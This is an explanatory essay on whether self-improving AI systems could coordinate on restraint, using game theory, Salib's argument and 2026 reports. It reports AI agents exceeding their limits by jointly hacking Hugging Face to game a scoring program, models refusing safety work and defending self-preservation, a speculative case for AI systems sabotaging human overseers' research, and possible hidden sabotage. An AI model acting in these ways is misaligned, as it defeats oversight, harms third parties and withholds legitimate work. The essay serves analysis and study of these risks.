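# Coordination among self-improving AI systems and how it scales with their number

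## What would self-improving AI systems have to coordinate about?

A self-improving system is an AI system that can make itself, or a successor, more capable through its own research and engineering. At the end of 2026, no AI did this without people, though AI already carried out much of the research behind new AI. If self-improving systems arrive, there will probably be several, built by rival companies, and each will have to take the others into account. They could race, share the work, or agree not to improve themselves for a while. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that they would have reasons to want such a pause, and he thinks the first few could reach and keep an agreement more easily than humans can. How far that holds depends on how many parties there are and what they are trying to coordinate.

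Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that repeats, with each improved system improving itself again, perhaps faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Usage elsewhere is inconsistent. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some people apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of the next model, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert says the strong version needs a closed loop, bigger gains in each round than in the last, and friction that doesn't cancel out the gains. He expects that friction will cancel them out. Even if he is right, a system can still be self-improving in the sense above.

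The possible parties to coordination also need defining. A developer is a company that builds AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Training produces a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands of instances can share the same weights. A system is whatever acts as a unit, usually a model together with its tools, memory and instructions. A system that takes many steps on its own is called an agent. The number of parties depends greatly on which of these is counted. Anthropic is one developer, but it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It is not obvious whether 30,000 copies would count as one party to an agreement or as 30,000.

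### How much AI research AI was doing by late 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, though they are self-reported. It says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also built an index of AI involvement in its research, on a scale from none to full autonomy. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had full autonomy in none of the areas measured. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction.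 OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

An outside estimate followed in November, after METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had been gaining capability at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, with high uncertainty. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes that the index may exaggerate the speed-up because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted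 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of capability gains. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

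Can the process feed itself, then? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it could not yet do so. Their condition is simpler than it looks. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, so that developers need about 1% less computing to train a model of a given ability. Let *s* be the percentage by which this directly raises the flow of further improvements, *c* the percentage by which it makes models more capable, and *r* the percentage by which that flow rises for each 1% gain in capability. Progress goes on accelerating, with no extra people or chips, when

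*s* + (*r* × *c*) > 1.

With invented values of 0.4 for *s*, 0.5 for *r* and 0.8 for *c*, the sum is 0.8. AI helps AI research in this example, but not enough to keep growth from slowing when resources are fixed.

To estimate the real values, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched. They call the calculation rough, think the gain has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's near-doubling does not refute their estimate, because Anthropic could speed up with AI's help while also adding staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives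 a similar threshold, also warns about the opposite mistake, since a system can cross into self-amplifying growth before anyone sees the acceleration.

### Three things to coordinate on

The most discussed possibility is a restraint agreement, in which AI systems agree not to improve themselves until they can do so safely by their own standards. A system might consider it unsafe to create a successor that could drop its aims, whether or not humans liked those aims.

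Self-improving systems might also divide research among themselves. Experiments use scarce chips, and if two systems run the same experiment, one of the runs is wasted. Lambert thinks duplication is a serious limit even inside a single company, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

AI systems could also coordinate to act against human wishes. Collusion is coordination among some parties at the expense of others, such as competing firms against buyers or AI systems against their overseers. Something like this has already happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the July attack, counted about 700 agents that took part. The episode shows many agents working together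 on something their developer had not sanctioned, but it is poor evidence about whether rival systems would cooperate, because the agents were OpenAI's own.

Human overseers might welcome an agreement among AI systems to exercise restraint, but they would not welcome collusion. Systems that can make and keep one kind of agreement, with no member able to break it secretly, can probably do the same with the other.

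### Working together and keeping a deal

Parties that share an aim face a teamwork problem when they must divide work, pass on information or settle on one choice. Anthropic describes an example from April 2026, in which several Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared their findings, and none had anything to gain by cheating the rest. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly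 to production-scale models.

An agreement problem arises when parties have conflicting aims, so that each may gain by breaking a deal that benefits all. AI developers face this problem. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for several laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its reason is that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. A developer that kept training while the others stopped would be free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

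Real cases mix shared and conflicting goals. Systems from rival developers might both want a research problem solved but disagree over who gets to use the answer. Most experiments with AI agents test only teamwork, and success at teamwork is weak evidence that agents can reach agreement when their goals conflict.

Both kinds of problem have a coordination cost, which is what the parties spend or lose in communicating, bargaining, checking and enforcing to make their actions fit together.

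Communication takes time even among those who want to cooperate. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents.

Bargaining means settling the terms of an agreement. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace for AI, but Ghaffary notes that industry leaders diverged on how to handle it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later asked Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Someone has to decide how long the wait should be, which laboratories count as frontier, and when the waiting period starts.

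Checking whether a party is keeping a deal is harder than it sounds. In November Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next big training run from that month to January, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. More openness would help, but a party that proves it is keeping a deal may have to reveal what its rivals most want to know. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly on the grounds that the details could show others how to go faster, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

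Enforcing an agreement means making sure that whoever breaks it ends up worse off. In November, Anthropic also adopted a rule of its own, which it has the power to lift. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

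### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each kind of trouble. In the examples below, two self-improving systems, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or improve themselves, and neither sees the other's choice before deciding. The numbers are invented scores for how well each result serves each system's aims, with A's score first.

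The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B self-improves |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A self-improves** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by improving itself. If B improves itself, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by improving itself. So A does better by improving itself whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore improve themselves and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This outcome, the bottom right, is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not stable, because either side can go from 3 to 5 by improving itself.

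Now change one number. Suppose that improving alone, while the other holds back, brings 2 instead of 5.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B self-improves |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A self-improves** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. A now prefers to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2), but still prefers to improve itself if B does (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each side in effect tosses a fair coin, but the slightest shift in expectations leads to one of the other two.

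A's best choice in the stag hunt depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. Holding back earns A an average of 3*p*, and improving earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Two systems that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore still race, only because each expects the other to.

Talking often helps here, but less than one might hope. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts, a player who plans to defect still prefers the other to cooperate. That is true in this table, where A gets 2 from improving itself if B holds back and only 1 if B does not. A would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, so B learns little from it.

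In the prisoner's dilemma promises are worth even less, and the parties need something that changes the scores, such as a penalty. If a system that breaks a deal while the other keeps it loses more than 2 points, its score drops from 5 to below the 3 it would get by keeping the deal. The penalty has to be larger when breaches can go undetected. It has to exceed 4 points if the other side catches half of all breaches, and 20 if it catches one in ten, so poor detection can make the required penalty too large to impose. Even a perfect penalty of this kind only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the systems may both show restraint or may both race.

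The 5 might also be too high. It is based on the assumption that a system that improves itself alone ends up better off by its own standards. If its successor might not share its aims, improving alone is risky, and the score could fall to 2 or lower even without a treaty or inspector.

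## Why might the first self-improving systems find it easy to agree?

Salib builds his case on that last possibility, that a system's successor might not share its aims. He posted *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* as a working paper in May 2023, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released it a year later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An improved AI threatens the unimproved system that made it, for the same reasons that very capable AI threatens people.
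2. AI systems will be able to see this danger before they can remove it.
3. So each system will prefer to wait until it can improve itself safely.
4. The systems can agree to wait, and can keep the agreement, even if each fears that the others will go ahead.

When Salib writes that an AI system fears or wants something, he means only that it acts as though it does.

### Why a system might fear its own successor

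Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its maker intended. Salib adopts the standard argument for worrying about AI: alignment is hard, a very capable system can have a terrible goal, and almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. This argument doesn't depend on the maker being human, so an AI that builds a stronger AI has the same problem.

People can't copy their values into an AI, because nobody has written human values down as code. Salib thinks an AI would also fail to pass on its goal by copying it into its successor, because the goal a developer programs may not be the one a system learns, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI on a simple game with locked chests and keys. It scored only for opening chests, but during training there were always more chests than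 keys. When the researchers moved it to a version with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI trained to make paper clips might have learned to care about bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a stronger successor on the same scoring rule, the successor might discover that casting works better and learn to care about casting instead. The successor would score higher, but it would compete with the original for metal. To prevent this, the original would have to find its own learned goals among billions of weights, which nobody knows how to do. Retraining its own weights would carry the same risk.

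The comparison with people also weakens Salib's argument. People understand the danger too, and they are building stronger AI anyway. Salib blames an arms race, but some developers may think the risk is worth taking, and an AI might agree. Suppose a system will make a million paper clips if it stays as it is. A successor that shared its aims would make a billion, and one that didn't would make none. If the system cares only about the expected number of paper clips, it should build the successor whenever the chance that it will share those aims is better than one in a thousand.

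Salib's best answer is that the system could wait, solve alignment, and then get the billion safely. But a system that waits may be shut down before it can benefit, since, as Salib notes, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

### Which ability comes first

How long a system waits before improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own aims. Salib goes through all six orders in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

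| Order of arrival | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then stops until it has solved alignment |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves without stopping |
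| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require most of what the previous one does, plus something more. To see the risk, a system has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be capable of advanced machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there are many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. Humans fit this pattern, since most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

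If alignment turned out to be easy enough to solve first, AI systems could improve themselves freely. But Salib points out that people would probably have solved it too, and could have aligned those systems with human aims.

The ranking is plausible, but it depends on effort as well as difficulty, as Salib says in a footnote. He thinks, though, that effort on the harder problems would mostly count towards the easier ones too. AI companies deliberately train models to do AI research. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement*, by Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja (2024), he says that a model can help produce a better one just by writing text for it to train on. A system could do that without great skill in computer science and, presumably, without thinking about its goals. He also concedes there that a system only slightly smarter than people might solve alignment quickly. The pause would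 then be short, and any restraint agreement would not have to last long.

### Gans's paper clip economy

Before Salib, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) used a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that an AI might refuse to create a more powerful one. Gans reissued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2026.

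The model is a "jungle economy", in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak and nobody needs to trade. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and *f*(*s*) describes how many resources people of strength *s* own. There is one AI, which starts with strength 0 and wants only to make paper clips. Reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*), so it ends up with

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

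The integral adds up everything owned by people weaker than *y*. If gaining a little more strength always brings in more than it uses up, the AI keeps getting stronger until it can take everything, as in the familiar story of a paper clip maker that consumes the world.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paper clip AI would have to switch on a second AI devoted to gaining power. That AI would be stronger than its maker and would put every resource into becoming stronger still, leaving nothing for paper clips. So the paper clip AI never switches it on, but it will switch on an AI that only researches better ways to make paper clips, because that one can't take anything from it.

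Salib objects to two strong assumptions here: that self-improvement requires building narrower, specialised AIs, and that the AI can't solve alignment. Gans discusses both. The paper clip AI might tell its helper to hand over resources and then stop, but Gans thinks the helper would stay on and keep gathering power, because it could never be sure its job was done and switching off would be irreversible. He leaves open whether a single AI could rewrite itself and keep its original goals. If it could, it would be free to pursue power again.

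Gans's model has only one AI and rules out coalitions, so it includes no agreements. Adding more paper clip AIs would probably not create a need for any. An AI that switches on a power-seeking helper ends up with nothing, whatever the others do, so none of them would have a reason to do it, whether there were two or two hundred. Salib drops Gans's strong assumptions, which makes his argument apply more widely but also means that a system may gain by going first, and this is why he needs his fourth step.

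### Improvements that look safe

Salib posted a short version of his paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Several commenters questioned whether self-improvement has to be so risky. A system could run on faster chips, add a search engine, learn more about the world, or train narrow tools for particular jobs. None of these changes would obviously alter its goals, and together they might take it well past human ability.

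Replying as petersalib, he agreed that some improvements carry less risk, though he thought it hard to be certain about them. He also expected the safer ones to bring smaller gains. In the full paper he adds that a system might need to build a chip factory to get better hardware, and that people would have a good chance of noticing. This seems a weak obstacle, since developers buy faster chips for their models anyway. He also thinks that running much faster could change a system's priorities, as it would for a human mind that suddenly found the physical world unbearably slow.

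Another suggestion was that the system make copies that can't copy themselves and last only until they finish a task. Salib worries about copies because many goals refer to the system that has them. If a system wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy will want to do the bending itself, so the system will have created competitors. But a copy that exists for an hour has little time to compete. Some risk remains, though a system under pressure from rivals might well accept it.

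A system could also change itself a little at a time, test the result, and restore a backup if its aims had drifted. Salib answers that the drifted version would want to keep its new aims and so would not restore the old ones. This is convincing if the system has to judge itself, but less so if the original keeps running and can restore the backup itself, much like a human developer testing a new model. The original would then be checking a system that is perhaps only slightly smarter than itself.

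So Salib's argument is strongest for large, sudden changes to a system's weights. A restraint agreement would have to define those changes, and the parties might disagree on the definition. A system with plenty of computing power would prefer a rule that permits more copies and faster chips, while a system with clever training methods would prefer one that restricts them.

### Three grounds for expecting agreement

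Even if every system wants to wait, each might still improve itself for fear that the others will. Salib gives three reasons why AI systems could escape this trap more easily than people. They might show one another their code, so that each can check what the others plan to do. If they are exact copies, each might be able to predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. There also might not be many systems that need to agree.

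Salib's point about readable code fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, at least for systems like today's. He thinks a system will wait because it can't read goals in a mass of weights, and so can't be sure what its successor would want. If so, it can't read a rival's goals in the rival's weights either. Salib admits in a footnote that this may be a hard problem. Systems that can solve it may also be close to solving alignment, after which they would have no reason to wait. A system could instead monitor a rival's chips to find out whether the rival is training a successor, which doesn't require understanding the rival's goals. But people could do that too, so it isn't a special advantage of AI.

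Salib devotes one paragraph to small numbers of systems. "A single self-improving AI has no difficulty coordinating with itself," he writes, and he thinks a few systems would coordinate more easily than the dozens of human laboratories that can advance AI. He imagines the first three, five or seven systems agreeing not to improve themselves. But he adds that people would probably keep building capable AI, which might lead to a "breakdown of AI coordination as the stock of agents" able to improve themselves grew.

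Coordination takes less work in a small group. Two parties need only one communication channel, and each has only one rival to watch. But a small number doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. The United States and the Soviet Union were only two parties, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

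Salib notes that human laboratories also coordinate badly because they are spread around the world, have different incentives, and often can't communicate freely. Systems built by rival companies would have most of the same problems. Each would run on its own company's machines under that company's security rules, and might have no way to contact its counterparts or even learn that they exist. So four systems that can't communicate may find it harder to agree than forty laboratories whose directors can meet.

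The systems' own restraint would not be enough if people kept improving AI. Salib suggests that the systems might stop people too, by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. This would be collusion against their overseers, and it would be harder to coordinate than restraint, because some system would have to act and risk discovery rather than just hold back, and each would prefer that another did it. A system that got caught might also expose the rest.

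### If the race is a stag hunt

In a footnote, Salib suggests that the race among human developers may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because they might all hold back to avoid disaster if each expected the others to do the same. He thinks a stag hunt may be somewhat easier to resolve, though still difficult.

A race among AI systems could be a stag hunt too, and his first premise helps to explain why. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between systems A and B, mutual restraint brings 3 each, improving alone brings 5, and mutual racing brings 1 each. Now suppose an improved A has a chance *q* of still sharing the original's aims, and A scores 0 if it doesn't. On average, improving alone then brings A 5*q*, and improving when B does too brings *q*. Holding back still brings A 3 if B also holds back and 0 if B improves.

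If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and improving is worth 5*pq* + (1 − *p*)*q*. As long as *q* is below 0.6, holding back is better when

*p* > *q* / (3 − 4*q*).

| Chance that the successor shares A's aims (*q*) | Average score for improving alone | How likely B's restraint must be before A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | above 9% |
| 40% | 2 | above 29% |
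| 50% | 2.5 | above 50% |
| 60% or more | 3 or more | no probability is high enough |

So a system that strongly distrusts its own successor needs very little trust in its rival. Below 60% the game is a stag hunt, and learning that the other side is also afraid could be enough to make both sides hold back. At 60% the temptation to defect returns, and above it the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, so the parties need penalties or some other way to bind themselves.

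Having fewer systems helps most in the stag hunt, because reassuring one rival is easier than reassuring twenty. But if A is sure that B will improve itself, A won't hold back even if it strongly fears its own successor, because it would gain nothing by holding back.

The fear would also fade as the systems got better at alignment. Progress that raises *q* from 40% to 70% would make a successor safer, but it would also make a restraint agreement harder to keep. To prevent any party from reaching the point where it would benefit from going first, the parties might have to work on alignment together, or at least disclose their progress.

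### Has progress levelled off?

Salib expects AI progress to plateau for a time once systems reach roughly human ability, because systems that clever will see the risk in improving themselves and decline to do it until they have solved alignment. Events can test at least part of this prediction.

AI progress did not level off in 2026, and METR found that it had sped up at Anthropic. It is debatable whether AI systems had reached Salib's threshold, since he means AI that can match an average person at every cognitive task. He also qualifies his prediction that progress will level off with "at least if the AIs have any say". They had little say in 2026, because people chose to train each new model and supervised the AI that helped. His prediction therefore still stands, but in a weaker form, because people could use AI to build AI far beyond human level before any system is in a position to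 refuse.

His argument also suggests that if today's models already see the danger and act on it, they should object to helping build their successors. Such objections would be easier to look for.

In the closest test, the UK AI Security Institute placed four models from 2025 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and asked them to help monitor or change another model, or a model with their own name (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety-related tasks, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or changing its values. In some refusals, the models defended self-preservation as legitimate in certain circumstances. In others, they declined to take part in their own training.

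This looks a little like what Salib predicts, since a system that cared about its aims would resist changes to them. The rest of the pattern fits his prediction badly. He expects systems to be wary of making AI more capable, but the models refused far less often when the task was ordinary research, such as improving a model's mathematics. Their refusal rate showed no overall difference when they were told that the model under study was a different one, although they might have seen that model as a replacement too. When they objected to training themselves, they tended to say that such work needed human approval and oversight, which is a different worry from Salib's. GPT-5 showed no similar pattern of refusals.

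*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) asked newer models to design experiments that might harm other models, if models can be harmed. Some of the experiments involved training. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the most concerns about how the experiments would treat their subjects, and it gave the subjects a way to leave in 29% of the impossible tasks it set up. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2% and showed almost no concern in any of the experiments. These concerns were about the welfare of the models under study, and no model in the reported examples worried that a successor would replace it or discard its aims.

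Refusals can also have more mundane causes. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing machine learning research, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to edit its own working files because it mistook them for suspicious code from someone else. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions explaining whose files they were.

None of this is good evidence that current models fear their successors, which weakens part of Salib's argument. He argued that systems would see the risk partly because GPT-4 could explain it when asked, but the models of 2026 show that a system can explain a danger without acting on it. Still, we can't infer from the lack of objections how a system with firm, long-term aims of its own would behave, because today's models may not have such aims. They may also have objections they don't express. Neither team found a model secretly sabotaging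 research, but Souly and colleagues warn that a model might do so only when it was confident of escaping notice.

There is also reason to expect willing helpers even if AI systems generally object to self-improvement, because a company that wants AI to do AI research will retrain or replace a model that keeps refusing. Salib similarly expects developers to discard systems that cheat to raise their scores if the cheating shows early in training. The first self-improving systems could therefore be the ones that object least to self-improvement, or the ones that hide their objections best. Differences between models also matter, because a restraint agreement among five systems fails if one of them sees no risk in self-improvement.

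## Do copies of one model count as one agent or many?

Salib imagines the first three, five or seven self-improving systems, which would probably run as far more than seven programs. If four laboratories each ran a self-improving model on the scale of Anthropic's 30,000 agents, an agreement to hold back could have four parties if each model counts as one, or 120,000 if each agent does.

Copies of a model might count as one agent if something controls them all, just as a company with thousands of employees can sign a contract as one party because its managers can bind the staff. They might also count as one because they want the same thing, or because they make the same choices even when they want different things.

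### Playing against an exact copy

The prisoner's dilemma shows why matching choices matter. In the earlier table, A and B score 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both improve themselves. If only one improves itself, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. B could be an exact copy of A, with the same weights, instructions and memory, facing the same choice at the same moment. Each would still try to maximize only its own score.

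Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it causes. A's choice has no effect on B's, and A does better by improving itself whether or not B holds back. So A improves itself, B does the same, and each gets a payoff of 1.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. If exact copies always choose alike, A can expect 3 points if it holds back and 1 if it improves itself, so A and B both hold back.

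Holding back can be better for A even if B's choice doesn't always match A's. Let *r* be the chance that B does whatever A does, whichever option A picks. Holding back is then worth 3*r* to A, and improving is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Holding back is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under causal decision theory, A should improve even when *r* is 100%.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. Oesterheld defends it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* with a game adapted from Hofstadter's. Twenty people who can't communicate each get a letter offering two options. Cooperating adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. The players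 also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about such puzzles. Oesterheld would cooperate, because that makes it more likely that the others do too.

The more players there are, the less alike they have to be for cooperation to pay. Cooperating costs a player $5, and the player receives $2 from each other player who cooperates. Suppose that one player's cooperation makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by some number of percentage points. With 20 players, the others can give up to $38 in total, so cooperating pays if that number is above about 13. With 100 players, it only has to be above about 2.5. With three players, cooperating doesn't pay however alike they are, because the other two can give at most $4 between them.

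So extra copies can make cooperation easier, though one would expect it to get harder as a group of strangers grows. But this result depends on each cooperator giving $2 to every other player, however many there are. If each cooperator had a fixed $38 to divide among the others, the threshold would stay at 13 points at any group size.

One defector might be enough to ruin a pause in self-improvement. Exact copies that always chose alike would either all keep the pause or all break it, but nearly identical copies might not. If each of 30,000 copies had an independent 1 in 30,000 chance of breaking the pause, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Rare events do happen at this scale. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in a month. Some of those decisions may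 have been harmless, but a pause that needed every copy to comply would be fragile.

Oesterheld concedes that our own decisions are less important as evidence of what other people will do, because we usually have other evidence. He therefore thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth, and applies it instead to beings in distant parts of the universe.

His concession matters for language models because they usually choose each word partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose A knows that its model holds back in 90% of cases like this one. It should then expect its copy, B, to hold back 90% of the time, whatever A does. The two would choose alike in 82% of cases, but A's choice would give it no new evidence about B's, so even evidential decision theory would recommend improving.

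### How copies become rivals

Superrationality doesn't require copies to share an aim, and Salib doubts that they would, because each copy of his metal-bending AI would want to do the bending itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he argues that systems are likely to have self-referential goals by default, because training has to reward a system for what it does. A system that was rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little about how to make one.

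This is a good reason to expect an AI's goals to refer to itself, but it doesn't settle what "itself" means. Developers often train a model by running many copies in parallel and using all the results to update one set of weights. The model could learn to pursue the success of the current run, or of anything with its weights. If the copies never interact during training, both goals would lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The behaviour would differ only later, when helping another copy would make the current run less successful.

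In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models refused about as often no matter which model was under study. This gives little sign that today's models treat another model with the same name as an extension of themselves.

Copies can also become rivals without having goals about themselves. Two copies that care only about serving their users can still end up on opposite sides of a negotiation, with one seeking the highest price for a house and the other the lowest. Their memories also diverge as they work, so one may know about a danger that the other has never encountered. Even when copies have identical goals, the group may not pursue them. Salib points out that corporations and governments often behave in ways that differ from what their members want.

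The argument from matching choices can still apply to copies with conflicting aims. Two exact copies that each want all the metal are rivals, but each could still reason that the other will do as it does. Different prompts and memories weaken the argument more, because they make the copies less likely to reason in the same way. Real instances nearly always differ in both, since there is little point in paying to run 30,000 agents that all do the same thing.

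### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them ended up on a message board that the agents had improvised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, were among those on the board.

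The fullest account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), which three researchers wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, so the incident gives an unusually detailed view of what copies do when they find one another. Each agent had its own task, memory and computing budget. The remaining agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype not meant for release, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says it was comparable in scale to Sol.

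Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible by accident. The board began when one agent concluded that its task was among them and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of these agents also had impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat the program that would score their work.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began to organise the others. According to METR, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents who took these assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

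While looking for a way to cheat, agents planned to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records that would reveal how the scoring worked. Early on July 11 one agent got access to data it should not have been able to reach, and another reproduced the result and posted it. A third dropped its own project, put out an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. By that afternoon roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack, and several agents were coordinating it and assigning jobs to others.

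Around 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined, but few of them seem to have objected. METR counted 533 agents active on the board in this period, and over 90% of those joined, some perhaps only briefly, so at most about 50 were active but didn't join. Many of the rest of the 500 had probably stopped running before the attack began, or arrived too late.

One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another kept going but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks". Many others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

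### Did they act as one?

Some of what happened looks like the work of a single agent running in many places. Agents often understood messages that seem too short to make sense on their own, and METR suggests that this may be because the sender and reader were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. One created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used, and about five hours later another apparently reinvented mailboxes without having seen the first. The agent that founded the main board also didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

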